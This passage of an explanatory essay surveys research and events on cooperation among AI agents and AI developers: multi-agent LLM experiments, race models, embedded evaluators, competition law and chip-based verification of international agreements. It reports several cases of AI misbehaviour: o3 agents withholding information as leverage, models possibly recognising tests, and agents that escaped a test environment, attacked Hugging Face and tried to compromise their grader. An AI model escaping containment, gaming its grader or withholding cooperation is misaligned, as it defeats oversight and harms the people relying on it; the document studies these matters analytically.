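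In such a merger, shared values would result from the deal, so they could not have made the deal possible. Before merging, each AI would need to know the other's real goals, and each might gain by misstating its own. Both would also need to know that the new agent had the agreed goal and controlled the resources they had promised.

Choosing how much weight the merged agent gives each goal could be difficult. Suppose one AI wants paperclips, the other wants staples, and a kilogram of steel makes 1,000 paperclips or 3,000 staples. If the merged agent values a paperclip as much as a staple, it will make only staples, and the first AI would have done better to stay separate. The AIs could agree on different weights or guarantee each goal a share of the steel, but they would have to settle those terms by ordinary bargaining.

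Critics doubt that anyone could separate a neural network's goals from the rest of it. Dai replies that AIs with separable goals could coordinate better and might outcompete AIs without them. He also worries that an AI that lets people shut it down could not easily merge with one that does not, so this safety measure might make it less able to cooperate with other AIs. These arguments are speculative because they assume AIs with much more clearly defined goals than today's systems appear to have.

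### Revealing a secret on conditions

An agent may know something important that its code does not show. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies agents that can reveal private information on condition that others have committed to respond in a certain way. This is useful when evidence that would settle a dispute could also help an opponent.

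Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting. A believes B is weak and puts its own chance of winning at 0.6, so it demands 0.65. In fact B is strong, and A's chance is only 0.35. B can expect 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55 from a fight but would get only 0.35 by accepting, so it refuses.

B could prove its strength by showing A how its defences work. But A would then discover a weak point, which would raise A's chance of winning to 0.55. B could then expect only 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35 from fighting, so A could keep demanding 0.65. B therefore keeps its defences secret and they fight, although both would do better with a deal.

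With conditional disclosure, B's program releases the evidence only if A's program has committed to accept 0.4 if B is strong. B then gets 0.6 instead of 0.55, and A gets 0.4 instead of the 0.25 it would expect from fighting. The commitment applies only if B is strong, so A loses nothing by making it if B is weak. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, under certain conditions, agents with such programs can reach efficient outcomes without a mediator.

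The commitment must also cover what A does with the evidence later. A human inspector cannot forget a weak point, but a program could in principle examine the evidence on a sealed machine, report only "strong" or "weak", and then be erased. This would be a software version of the information barrier at a missile factory, and both sides would again have to trust the machine.

### Testing four mechanisms on language models

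Proofs about ideal programs do not show how existing AI agents behave. Many of these agents run on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six LLMs against each other in four social dilemmas, including a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Recent models consistently defected when they played only once and nothing was added to the game to encourage cooperation. The researchers then added mechanisms that should make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish player.

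Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, reports the results on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | What it adds | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.072 |
| Repetition | The same agents meet for many rounds | 0.587 |
| Reputation, short record | Agents change partners and see each new partner's recent dealings | 0.321 |
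| Reputation, long record | Agents also see the dealings of former partners, their former partners, and so on | 0.227 |
| Mediation | Agents can let a third party with a public plan choose for them | 0.695 |
| Contracts | Agents can agree on payments that depend on what each does | 0.801 |

The prisoner's dilemma shows why contracts help. Suppose both agents agree that a lone defector must pay the cooperator 2 points. The defector then ends up with 1 point and the cooperator with 2, so each agent does better to cooperate whatever the other does. A mediator can cooperate for both agents if both delegate to it, and defect for an agent that delegates alone, so that delegating never leaves an agent worse off than defecting.

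In theory, all four mechanisms can support any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the original game, so the large differences in results reflect how well the models used the versions tested. Reputation, which depends most on information about other agents, did worst, and longer records made its results even worse. Tewolde suggests that models find it harder to interpret a history than to read a contract, and notes that the agents had no way to agree on a norm for judging past behaviour. Reputation might do much better with such a norm.

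Contracts also had an advantage they might lack in practice, because the experimenters guaranteed every payment. Two companies whose agents make a contract would need a court or a payment system to enforce it.

The researchers also simulated a population in which the models that earned more became more common. The scores for repetition, mediation and contracts rose to at least 0.99, while the score without any mechanism fell to 0.021. This gives some reason to expect these mechanisms to still work with agents that are better at pursuing their own interests. But the simulation only changed how common the six models were, so it could not produce a new model that found a loophole in the contracts.

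### Telling models how similar they are

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told each of nine models how similar it was to the other player, as a figure from 0 to 100 percent, before a single-round prisoner's dilemma. They collected ten decisions from each model at each level of similarity.

Six of the models always defected at a score of 0 percent, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent, and always cooperated at 100 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, and the older GPT-4o chose fairly randomly. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time at a score of 80 percent, but stopped cooperating at higher scores.

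As in Fischer's theory about people, cooperating has the higher expected payoff once the other player is likely enough to match a model's choice. The probability required depends on what the model expects from a player who does not match its choice. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the threshold is 0.75 if that player does the opposite, as Fischer assumes, and 0.5 if that player always defects. Kundu and colleagues found both assumptions in the models' written reasoning, though the models more often expected such a player to defect.

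The models mostly justified cooperation by their own gain and rarely by the welfare of both players. They therefore seem to have used likeness as information about what the other player would do. But they were bad at judging whether that information was reliable. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that came from random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognised these scores as noise, yet still cooperated about 25 and 67 percent of the time, respectively, when the score was 100 percent. Someone could exploit such models by inventing a high score.

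The models also overestimated how similar they were. One test used their answers to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very difficult academic questions. When the similarity score was based on how often the answers agreed, the models nearly always defected and earned 1.02 points on average. When each model instead rated its own similarity after reading another model's answers and reasoning, its overestimate led it to cooperate more, and the average rose to 1.62.

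These results may not carry over to newer models. Kundu and colleagues expect that future models may examine a score more critically, which would make false scores less effective. They also cite an evaluation by the AI company Anthropic in which more capable models were more willing to treat their own choice as evidence of what a similar agent would do. If that trend continues, true scores may become more effective.

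### When sharing costs nothing

Some agents fail to cooperate even when they would lose nothing by cooperating. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) ran ten agents for 20 rounds and gave each agent two tasks at a time. Every task required four pieces of information, many of which other agents held. Agents could request pieces and send copies to others without penalty, and the researchers told all of them to maximise the group's total revenue. If every agent asked for what it needed and answered every request, the group finished about 204 tasks.

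All ten agents in a group ran on the same model. Groups using OpenAI's o3 reached 17 percent of the best result, while those using the weaker o3-mini reached 50 percent. Across eight models, general ability did not predict how well a group did, though eight models are too few to rule out a relationship.

To find out why groups failed, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. If the system sends all the requests, a poor result suggests that agents are not sharing. If it answers all the requests, a poor result suggests that agents are bad at asking for information or finishing tasks.

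| Model | Normal play | System sends all requests | System answers all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

The o3 agents could evidently do the work, but did not share enough. They mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage in about 39 percent of their private notes, while the Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agents never did. The result for o3-mini is harder to interpret. In normal play its agents answered about 95 percent of requests, yet the group did much worse when the system sent the requests for them. The larger number of requests may have changed how the agents behaved, so this test may understate o3-mini's willingness to share.

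A small reward for sharing nearly tripled o3's output, to about half of the best result. The researchers paid an agent $1,000 for each piece of information it shared, compared with $10,000 for a finished task. Spelling out what to do (ask, send, submit) raised o3's output by 83 percent. The reward made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already sharing nearly everything.

These agents were copies of one another, had the same instructions and could communicate freely, but that was not enough to make o3 cooperate. Telling the agents to pursue a common goal did not ensure that they acted as though they wanted it. All eight models date from 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence of which current models share information. The method of separating unwillingness from incompetence should still be useful for testing new models.

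### Why copies are a confusing test

Copies of a model tend to have similar goals, but they can also predict each other and often guess where the other will look for a message. If two copies cooperate, an observer cannot easily tell whether the reason is their similar goals or their ability to predict each other. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident, some of which appeared to sacrifice their own chances of success to help the group. They may have valued the group's success for its own sake, or helped only because it served their own goals.

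Giving two copies of an AI agent opposed interests is one way to test why they help each other. They should keep helping if they care about their group, but stop if they help because they share goals.

Perrault and Wilder tested three recent models in a simulated economy. Each model earned credits by doing tasks, paid 10 credits a round to keep running, and faced shutdown if its balance fell below zero. It chose between options that affected its own credits and another model's. The researchers varied how they described the other model and whether future partners would learn of the choice.

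GPT-5.6 Sol valued another model's credits as much as its own if that model was its "continuation", its "fork", or a different model with similar goals, and less in other cases. This suggests that shared goals can explain some of the generosity towards copies. But Sol often accepted its own shutdown to give a continuation 10,000 extra credits and almost never did so for a fork, although the two descriptions differed only in that word. Shared goals cannot explain that difference. Sol was also more generous with credits when future partners would see its choices, so reputation mattered too.

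Claude Fable 5.1 treated almost every other model generously, whether or not its choices were public. The main exception was a model said to spend its spare credits on video games. Fable was more willing to let the system shut that model down. An arrangement based on reputation might therefore improve Sol's behaviour but make little difference to Fable's.

Perrault and Wilder warn that small changes in how they described the situation could greatly change these results. The models may also have known they were being tested. GLM 5.3, the third model, mentioned this possibility in 19 percent of a sample of its ordinary responses. The researchers expect later models to have more stable dispositions, so these findings are more useful for designing tests than for predicting what newer agents will do.

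### The case for richer shared values and norms

Contracts and readable code work best when the parties can foresee what might happen. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents also need shared understandings of values and norms to negotiate well. They fear that agents pursuing only their own preferences could escalate a minor trade dispute into threats of sanctions and cyberattacks. They think only narrow kinds of agents can reveal their source code or an exact list of their preferences. They propose that language-model agents instead make commitments in terms of their values, so that others would know what outcomes the agents want and what norms they will follow in many different situations.

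Suppose two delivery companies let their agents negotiate a contract to share a warehouse. The contract covers rent and opening hours but not floods, and then a flood destroys half the building. If each agent knows that the other follows a norm of splitting unexpected losses equally, they can quickly agree on what to do. Without that norm, they would have to bargain again, perhaps when one company urgently needs the space.

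This is a good argument for shared norms, and the poor results for reputation in *CoopEval* give it some indirect support. It is a weaker argument for shared values, in the sense of wanting the same outcomes, because the two companies can follow the same rule about losses while competing for the same customers, just as two opposing armies can respect a white flag. Knowing a partner's values also helps an agent predict what the partner will do, but the agent can use that information without sharing the values.

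Edelman and colleagues have not tested their proposal for negotiation, and they list as an open question how to stop agents from falsely claiming to have principles. Until someone answers that question, an agent's stated values are weak evidence of how it will act. Its past conduct would be better evidence, but a newly released model has little of it, and an update may change how an older model behaves.

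## Setting up information exchange between competing AI developers

The companies that build these agents compete for customers, researchers and investors, but a serious accident at one of them could harm them all. This shared danger may not be enough to make them careful. In the race model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), competitors rush to deploy a risky technology however large the catastrophe would be. A company that expects its rival to deploy anyway may see little point in waiting, since it would lose the race and still suffer from any disaster. Each company therefore needs reliable information that the others are holding back too. But some information could make them less careful, and they should not share it.

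### How knowing a rival's strength can add to the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise the result is a disaster, worth 0 to everyone. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the others, where e is enmity. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

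Suppose there are two teams, e is 1 and µ is 2. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose complete safety. A team that cut its safety level by 0.1 would raise its chance of winning by about 0.05. But it would also add 0.1 to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, so it would gain nothing.

If each team knows only its own capability, its best safety level is half that capability. A team with a capability of 1.4 chooses 0.7, which means a 30 percent risk of disaster if it wins.

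If both teams know both capabilities, only the gap between them matters. Suppose the leader has 1.4 and the follower 1.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.3, it would score 1.1, and the follower could win with a safety level just below 0.1. The follower would accept a 90 percent risk of disaster because losing is as bad for it as a disaster. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its own safety level to 0.2, the size of its lead, which leaves an 80 percent risk of disaster. If the follower's capability were only 0.2, the leader could win with complete safety.

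Knowing a rival's capability reduces the danger when the teams' capabilities are far apart and increases it when they are close. Armstrong and his colleagues give formulas for the average risk of disaster with two teams.

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
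| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is always safest in this model, but companies can't choose to forget what they can do, so the more practical question is whether they should tell each other. Openness is safer than secrecy when enmity (e) is low and cutting corners matters a lot compared with skill (a low µ). More competitors usually increase the risk. With five teams, e at 1 and µ at 2, it rises to 60 percent under ignorance and 67 percent under either secrecy or openness.

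Lower enmity between teams always reduces the risk, but more information sometimes raises it. This counts against the idea that information exchange can replace shared values, because a team with low enmity partly shares its rival's goals.

In the model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Its decisiveness parameter, m, measures how reliably a better score wins. A team whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1, 77 percent if m is 6, and almost always if m is 50.

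When luck matters more, a team gains less by cutting safety. Luck makes the most difference for two close rivals who know they are close, because when it matters little, even a tiny cut could decide the race. In the cases Emery-Xu and his colleagues plot, sharing capabilities is more dangerous than keeping them private when m is above about 6, and safer when m is below that.

The researchers illustrate both effects with historical examples. In the late 1950s the United States thought it was far behind the Soviet Union in long-range missiles and rushed to build more. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4, so better information might have slowed the race. But when the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, the Americans learned that they were behind and sped up their own neglected programme. The examples make both effects plausible, but the researchers chose them to fit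 the model.

Conditions in AI seem closer to the dangerous case. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be high when a new technology improves on an existing one, as most new AI models do. American developers are also rarely more than a few months apart, says Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Rivals can already test each other's released models, so the information most likely to do harm is about unreleased models and how fast they are improving.

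Losing companies can also cause accidents. In the first model only the winner's precautions matter, but Emery-Xu and colleagues also study races in which the loser's precautions count. With the highest enmity, equal responsibility and no information about capabilities, each side may choose only half as much safety, because it bears the full burden of its precautions and gets half the benefit. Companies therefore have a reason to help even a trailing rival become safer.

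Neither model lets the teams make an agreement, which is a serious limitation. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. A company that has promised to limit its training may have to show somebody what it is training, but it doesn't have to show a rival.

### Sorting what to exchange

How useful a piece of information is for safety has little to do with how useful it is to a competitor. The rankings below are rough judgements, and a particular incident or test could easily be an exception.

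| Information | Value for safety | Value to a rival | Who should receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | High, since others can fix the same fault before it hurts anyone | Low, though a report may embarrass the company or reveal an unreleased model | Other developers and a government office, without details that would help an attacker |
| Results of safety tests | High if companies use comparable tests | Moderate, since a test for dangerous abilities also measures capability | Other developers for released models, outside evaluators for unreleased ones |
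| Safety methods | High | Usually low | Everyone |
| Capability levels | Moderate, since they show which precautions are necessary | High | Outside evaluators or a regulator |
| Training plans | High for checking a promise to slow down, otherwise low | Very high | Outside evaluators or a regulator |

Sharing safety methods can sometimes do harm. Training models on human feedback, for example, began partly as safety research and became essential to commercial chatbots. A leader may still gain by sharing useful knowledge. *The IAEA Solution* models a deal in which a laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return, and finds that such a deal can sometimes be self-enforcing.

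Sharing incident reports seems the easiest way to start, but each company would rather read its rivals' reports than write its own. Suppose four companies each discover one fault a year. A company that reports a fault loses 3 points from bad publicity, and each of the others gains 5 points from the report. If all four report, each gains 15 points from the others' reports and loses 3 from its own. A company that doesn't report while the others do gains the full 15. Its rivals can't infer much from its silence, because they don't know whether it had anything to report.

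### What companies tell each other and the state

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A member can often believe such a report because it can try the same attack on its own model. This makes the Forum useful for reporting technical faults, but members have no comparable way to find out what the others left out.

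In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results. One finding was that Anthropic's models refused to answer much more often when they were unsure, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more questions but made more mistakes. Each company could trust the results about the other's models because it had run the tests itself. Outsiders also had some reason to trust them, since neither company gains by flattering a competitor, but both might go easy on each other to stay on good terms. The tests revealed little about capability that customers could not have discovered, and nothing about models still in training.

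Some laws now require AI developers to report safety incidents. California's SB 53 makes large developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and warn an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours. Anthropic supported both laws and a similar bill in Illinois, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a cold war playbook*. The risk of a fine makes these reports more believable than statements that carry no penalty if false, but the state still has to find out that an incident happened.

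It can be difficult for AI developers to learn about incidents at a rival company. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and tried to compromise the system that was grading them. Hugging Face was outside OpenAI and could raise the alarm. If agents do something similar entirely inside their developer's own systems, only the developer may know.

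### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every leading AI developer let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom bank regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic promised to admit such evaluators whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said the same day that OpenAI would admit them too.

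Like a trusted third party in arms control, evaluators of this kind can see an AI company's secrets and publish only their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) justifies this arrangement by explaining that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors.

Anthropic started carrying out its promise within weeks. On 15 October it announced that it had given such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can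 insist on removing narrowly defined kinds of information. METR can object publicly without revealing what was removed.

METR has the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access, and other evaluators have less. Evaluators on the lowest level investigate a narrow question and need permission to publish. One of them is SecureBio, a nonprofit working on biological risks, which is reviewing the part of an Anthropic risk report that covers biological and chemical weapons. Evaluators on the middle level receive more information and can publish without permission, though Anthropic can still remove some of what they write.

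These terms resemble managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Anthropic withholds the design of its models because evaluators may also work for its competitors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the team inside Anthropic has learned. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it leaves fewer people who can notice the team's mistakes.

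METR's right to object to removals from its reports makes those removals easier to trust. If METR doesn't object to one, readers have some reason to think it is justified. This works only as long as METR is willing to displease the company that gives it access. Reuters reported earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish, though Anthropic later became more flexible.

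A METR report on Anthropic that autumn tested the arrangement. METR concluded that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI systems doing research probably explained most of the acceleration. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected this. Close access therefore gave outsiders important information they could not easily have obtained otherwise.

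METR also said that Anthropic had removed some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement where they would most like to check it. But publishing everything might also have done harm, because a detailed account of how fast Anthropic is improving its models could lead a close competitor to cut corners. Even the headline figure may have done so. An evaluator could give such findings to a regulator in full and publish only what the public needs to judge the company's precautions.

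In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, published in December, thezvi argues that the developers have not delivered fully employee-like access because they have intellectual property to hide. That seems fair, given what METR's team can't see. The evaluators can still check many safety practices without knowing a model's design, but they can't easily rule out a danger that depends on the design.

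Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators, which makes it harder for a rival to rely on the results. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says that METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Anthropic has a closer financial relationship with another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, and that nobody has yet settled how to pay for independent evaluation. Neither relationship proves bias, but a competitor deciding whether to slow down would probably want some say in choosing the evaluators.

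### Promises to slow down

In his essay, Amodei calls for inspections and also argues that companies should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He links to a July 2026 open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". He wants developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits, and their governments to then seek agreements with authoritarian governments.

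The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it and promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks its promise mainly risks its reputation. The public also can't tell much from the signatures, because a company that meant to admit only a friendly auditor could have signed just as easily.

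Amodei (2026) went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asking for laws that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that build their successors, and a slower pace of development overall. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment.

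Anthropic also adopted a small version of the speed limit. Freedom Bunker reports that when a new model advances the frontier, the company waits 14 days before using it for research on later models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

A six-week delay is a costly signal if Anthropic leads its rivals by only a few months. Google released four new models between mid-October and 18 November, so Anthropic may well have lost some ground by waiting. The signal would be stronger if outsiders knew that Anthropic could otherwise have started in November, because a company that wasn't ready, or was short of computing power, could announce a delay without giving anything up. METR's team may be able to tell whether Anthropic could have started then. However, rivals also learn from the announcement roughly how much time they have to catch up.

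According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published figures in November showing how its models' perplexity had improved over time, asked other developers to do the same, and suggested using the measure to pace development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. A common measure would help companies agree on a limit and notice when someone exceeds it. But without a limit, it would only show close rivals how close they are, which may be dangerous, judging by the race models. The companies would do better to agree on the limit first, and perhaps to give their figures only to an evaluator who reports whether each company is within it.

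We can estimate how much evaluators would help such an agreement. Suppose a company gains 6 immediately by secretly breaking a limit on training, but loses 2 in every later quarter if the others find out and abandon the agreement. If the others have a 20 percent chance of finding out before the next quarter, the company keeps its word only if its discount factor is at least 6/(6 + 0.4), or 0.94. If evaluators raise that chance to 90 percent, the minimum falls to 0.77.

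Evaluators cannot solve the commitment problem if a single breach would give the cheater a permanent lead, which might happen if AI systems become able to improve themselves very quickly. The speed limit that Amodei proposes could make such a sudden shift in power less likely, giving the companies more reason to keep their other promises. It could also give people time to study each new model.

### Why rivals are agreeing now

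The companies may be agreeing because they share values, because recent events gave them the same information, or because it suits their business. Amodei attributes his change of mind to new information: AI systems were speeding up AI research, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He also says that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. If his values have stayed the same since then, they alone cannot explain why he changed his mind.

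The timing supports this account. METR published its investigation of the attack on 26 August, and Amodei's essay appeared 17 days later. Altman said pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI in recent weeks. The attack was also common knowledge in the industry, so a company that proposed to slow down could expect the others to understand why.

But the leaders did not all draw the same conclusion. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A company that kept training while withholding its products would still be racing, and its rivals would know less about its progress.

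Business interests may also explain some of the agreement. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic was preparing to go public when Amodei published his essay. The American Conservative argues that expensive rules would protect large companies from new competitors. That argument fits the companies' support for audits, which they can afford more easily than small firms can, but it fits less well with Anthropic's decision to delay its next model, unless the company thinks an accident would harm it more than losing six weeks of work.

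The evidence somewhat favours common information as the cause of the change, with business interests making some of the proposals easier to accept. A rival can make a deal without settling this, but it should ask how long each motive is likely to last. A company that supports restraint because it fears an accident may change its mind if a few years pass without one. Support meant to please investors may end even sooner, if they start to worry that the company is falling behind.

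### What competition law allows

Rivals who agree to slow down may be breaking the law. The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explain that courts treat some agreements as illegal *per se*, which means companies can't defend them by pointing to their benefits. These include agreements between competitors simply to restrict output. Courts judge most other cooperation under the *rule of reason*, weighing its benefits against its harm to competition.

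An agreement to develop AI more slowly could look like a restriction on output, and it might be illegal even if the developers meant well. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings. AI developers could argue that their case is different because an accident might harm people all over the world, but they could not be confident of winning.

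Holland & Knight think that a court would treat companies much more favorably if they research safety together but each decides its own timetable. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act partially protects such projects. Courts apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures, and a venture that notifies the government can limit the damages it would owe if it lost a case. The Act therefore helps companies that develop a safety test together, but it probably doesn't help those that agree to delay their next models.

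Competition law and the race models therefore suggest similar limits on what companies should tell each other directly. Both suggest that sharing information about incidents and safety methods is fairly safe, while sharing capability levels and training plans is risky. Sharing the latter could make a race more dangerous and help the companies coordinate against their customers, as the published invoice prices probably helped the Danish concrete producers do.

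Uncertainty about the law may also prevent useful exchanges that a court would allow. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of an investigation may deter companies from testing models together or sharing safety information, even when doing so is clearly beneficial. According to an article in Lawfare, one leading developer says it expects to slow down or pause if others near the frontier do so "in a verifiable manner". If legal risk keeps rivals from discussing this offer with the developer, they may never find out whether a deal was possible.

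Amodei suggests two ways around the problem: the government could mediate between the companies, or it could waive the competition rules. A waiver would have to be narrow, because if it covered anything the companies called safety, they could use it to delay products or keep prices high. It could apply only to a published limit that a regulator has approved, and expire after a fixed time unless the regulator renewed it.

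Companies do not need a waiver to admit embedded evaluators, since each can do so without making an agreement with its rivals. They also would not need one to follow a limit that Congress imposes, because they would be obeying a law. Amodei prefers a legal limit partly because it would cover developers who refuse to cooperate. It would not cover developers in China, whose models he thinks are rarely more than six to twelve months behind.

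## Verifying AI agreements between rival states

If American law made AI developers slow down, Chinese developers could use the time to catch up. The United States may therefore refuse to restrain its own companies unless China does the same, and China has the same worry about American developers. To maintain an agreement to slow down, each government would have to learn a good deal about the other's AI industry, and neither is likely to simply trust what the other reports.

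### Four things to check

Suppose both countries agree that nobody will release a very large model until it has passed certain safety tests. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divide the job of checking such a rule into four questions:

- Did each developer train and run its models in the way it declared?
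- Do those models satisfy the rule?
- Did the declared data centres do any other large job in secret?
- Does the country have a large data centre, or a scattered collection of chips, that it has not declared?

A government that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 90 percent of the time but a hidden data centre only 30 percent of the time, it will build a hidden data centre. Catching 99 percent of false declarations would not change that choice.

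Baker and colleagues base all four checks on AI chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips for months, and chips are harder to hide than data or algorithms, which take up almost no space. But the checks can miss small jobs, such as training a narrow military model. Breaches also become easier as chips improve and algorithms need less computing. If a forbidden model takes 8,000 chips today and the number halves every year, it will take 1,000 in three years. Baker and colleagues therefore expect verification to slow the spread of a new capability and give governments time to prepare, but not to stop the spread permanently.

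### Counting chips and visiting data centres

Inspectors could track chips from the factory to the data centre and check them there periodically. Satellite images, including infrared ones, can reveal large data centres, and suppliers of cooling or electrical equipment may know about others. None of this needs new technology, but small errors matter. If inspectors can't account for 2 percent of a country's million chips, the missing 20,000 are enough for several clusters of the size that worries Baker and colleagues.

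Counting China's chips may be getting harder. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China was ordering few of the American chips it could still buy, because it was trying to develop its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. American sales records don't cover chips that China makes for itself. Chinese companies have also rented computing power in other countries, so an agreement would need those countries to cooperate.

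*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues at Oxford, 2025) makes the even more pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train a large model across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. If so, inspectors could not concentrate on a few enormous buildings.

Random visits can still work well if a country has declared its sites honestly. Suppose it has declared 100 sites and is breaking the rules at five of them. Inspectors who pick 20 at random will miss all five with probability (80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76)/(100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96), or about 0.32, so they find at least one with probability 0.68.

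| Situation | Chance of finding at least one breach |
|---|---|
| Inspectors visit 20 of 100 sites, five in breach | 0.68 |
| The same, but only one site is in breach | 0.20 |
| The same five breaches, with a second random draw of 20 sites later | 0.90 |
| One draw, but inspectors recognise a breach only half the time | 0.41 |
| One draw, but all five breaches are at undeclared sites | 0 |

Random inspections of declared sites cannot detect work at undeclared ones. They therefore give a cheating state a reason to move forbidden work to undeclared sites, where only chip counts, informants or spies are likely to find it.

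Inspectors may also struggle to recognise a breach. A missile is still recognisable when they arrive, but a data centre's operators can stop a forbidden computing job before then, and the chips look much the same whatever they are computing.

### Finding out what the chips are running

One method compares how much computing a data centre did with how much its operator declared. Inspectors estimate the total from sensors that measure the chips' power use. They then re-run randomly chosen parts of the declared job on computers that both sides trust. If a developer says it spent ten days training a permitted model, and the re-run suggests six were enough, it must account for the other four days. However, the estimates are rough, and a 5 percent error at a site with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 5,000 of them.

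Network taps, which copy the data passing between chips, could reveal more. But Baker and colleagues report that the most thorough taps would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around the chips. Monitoring every chip closely could also take millions of devices.

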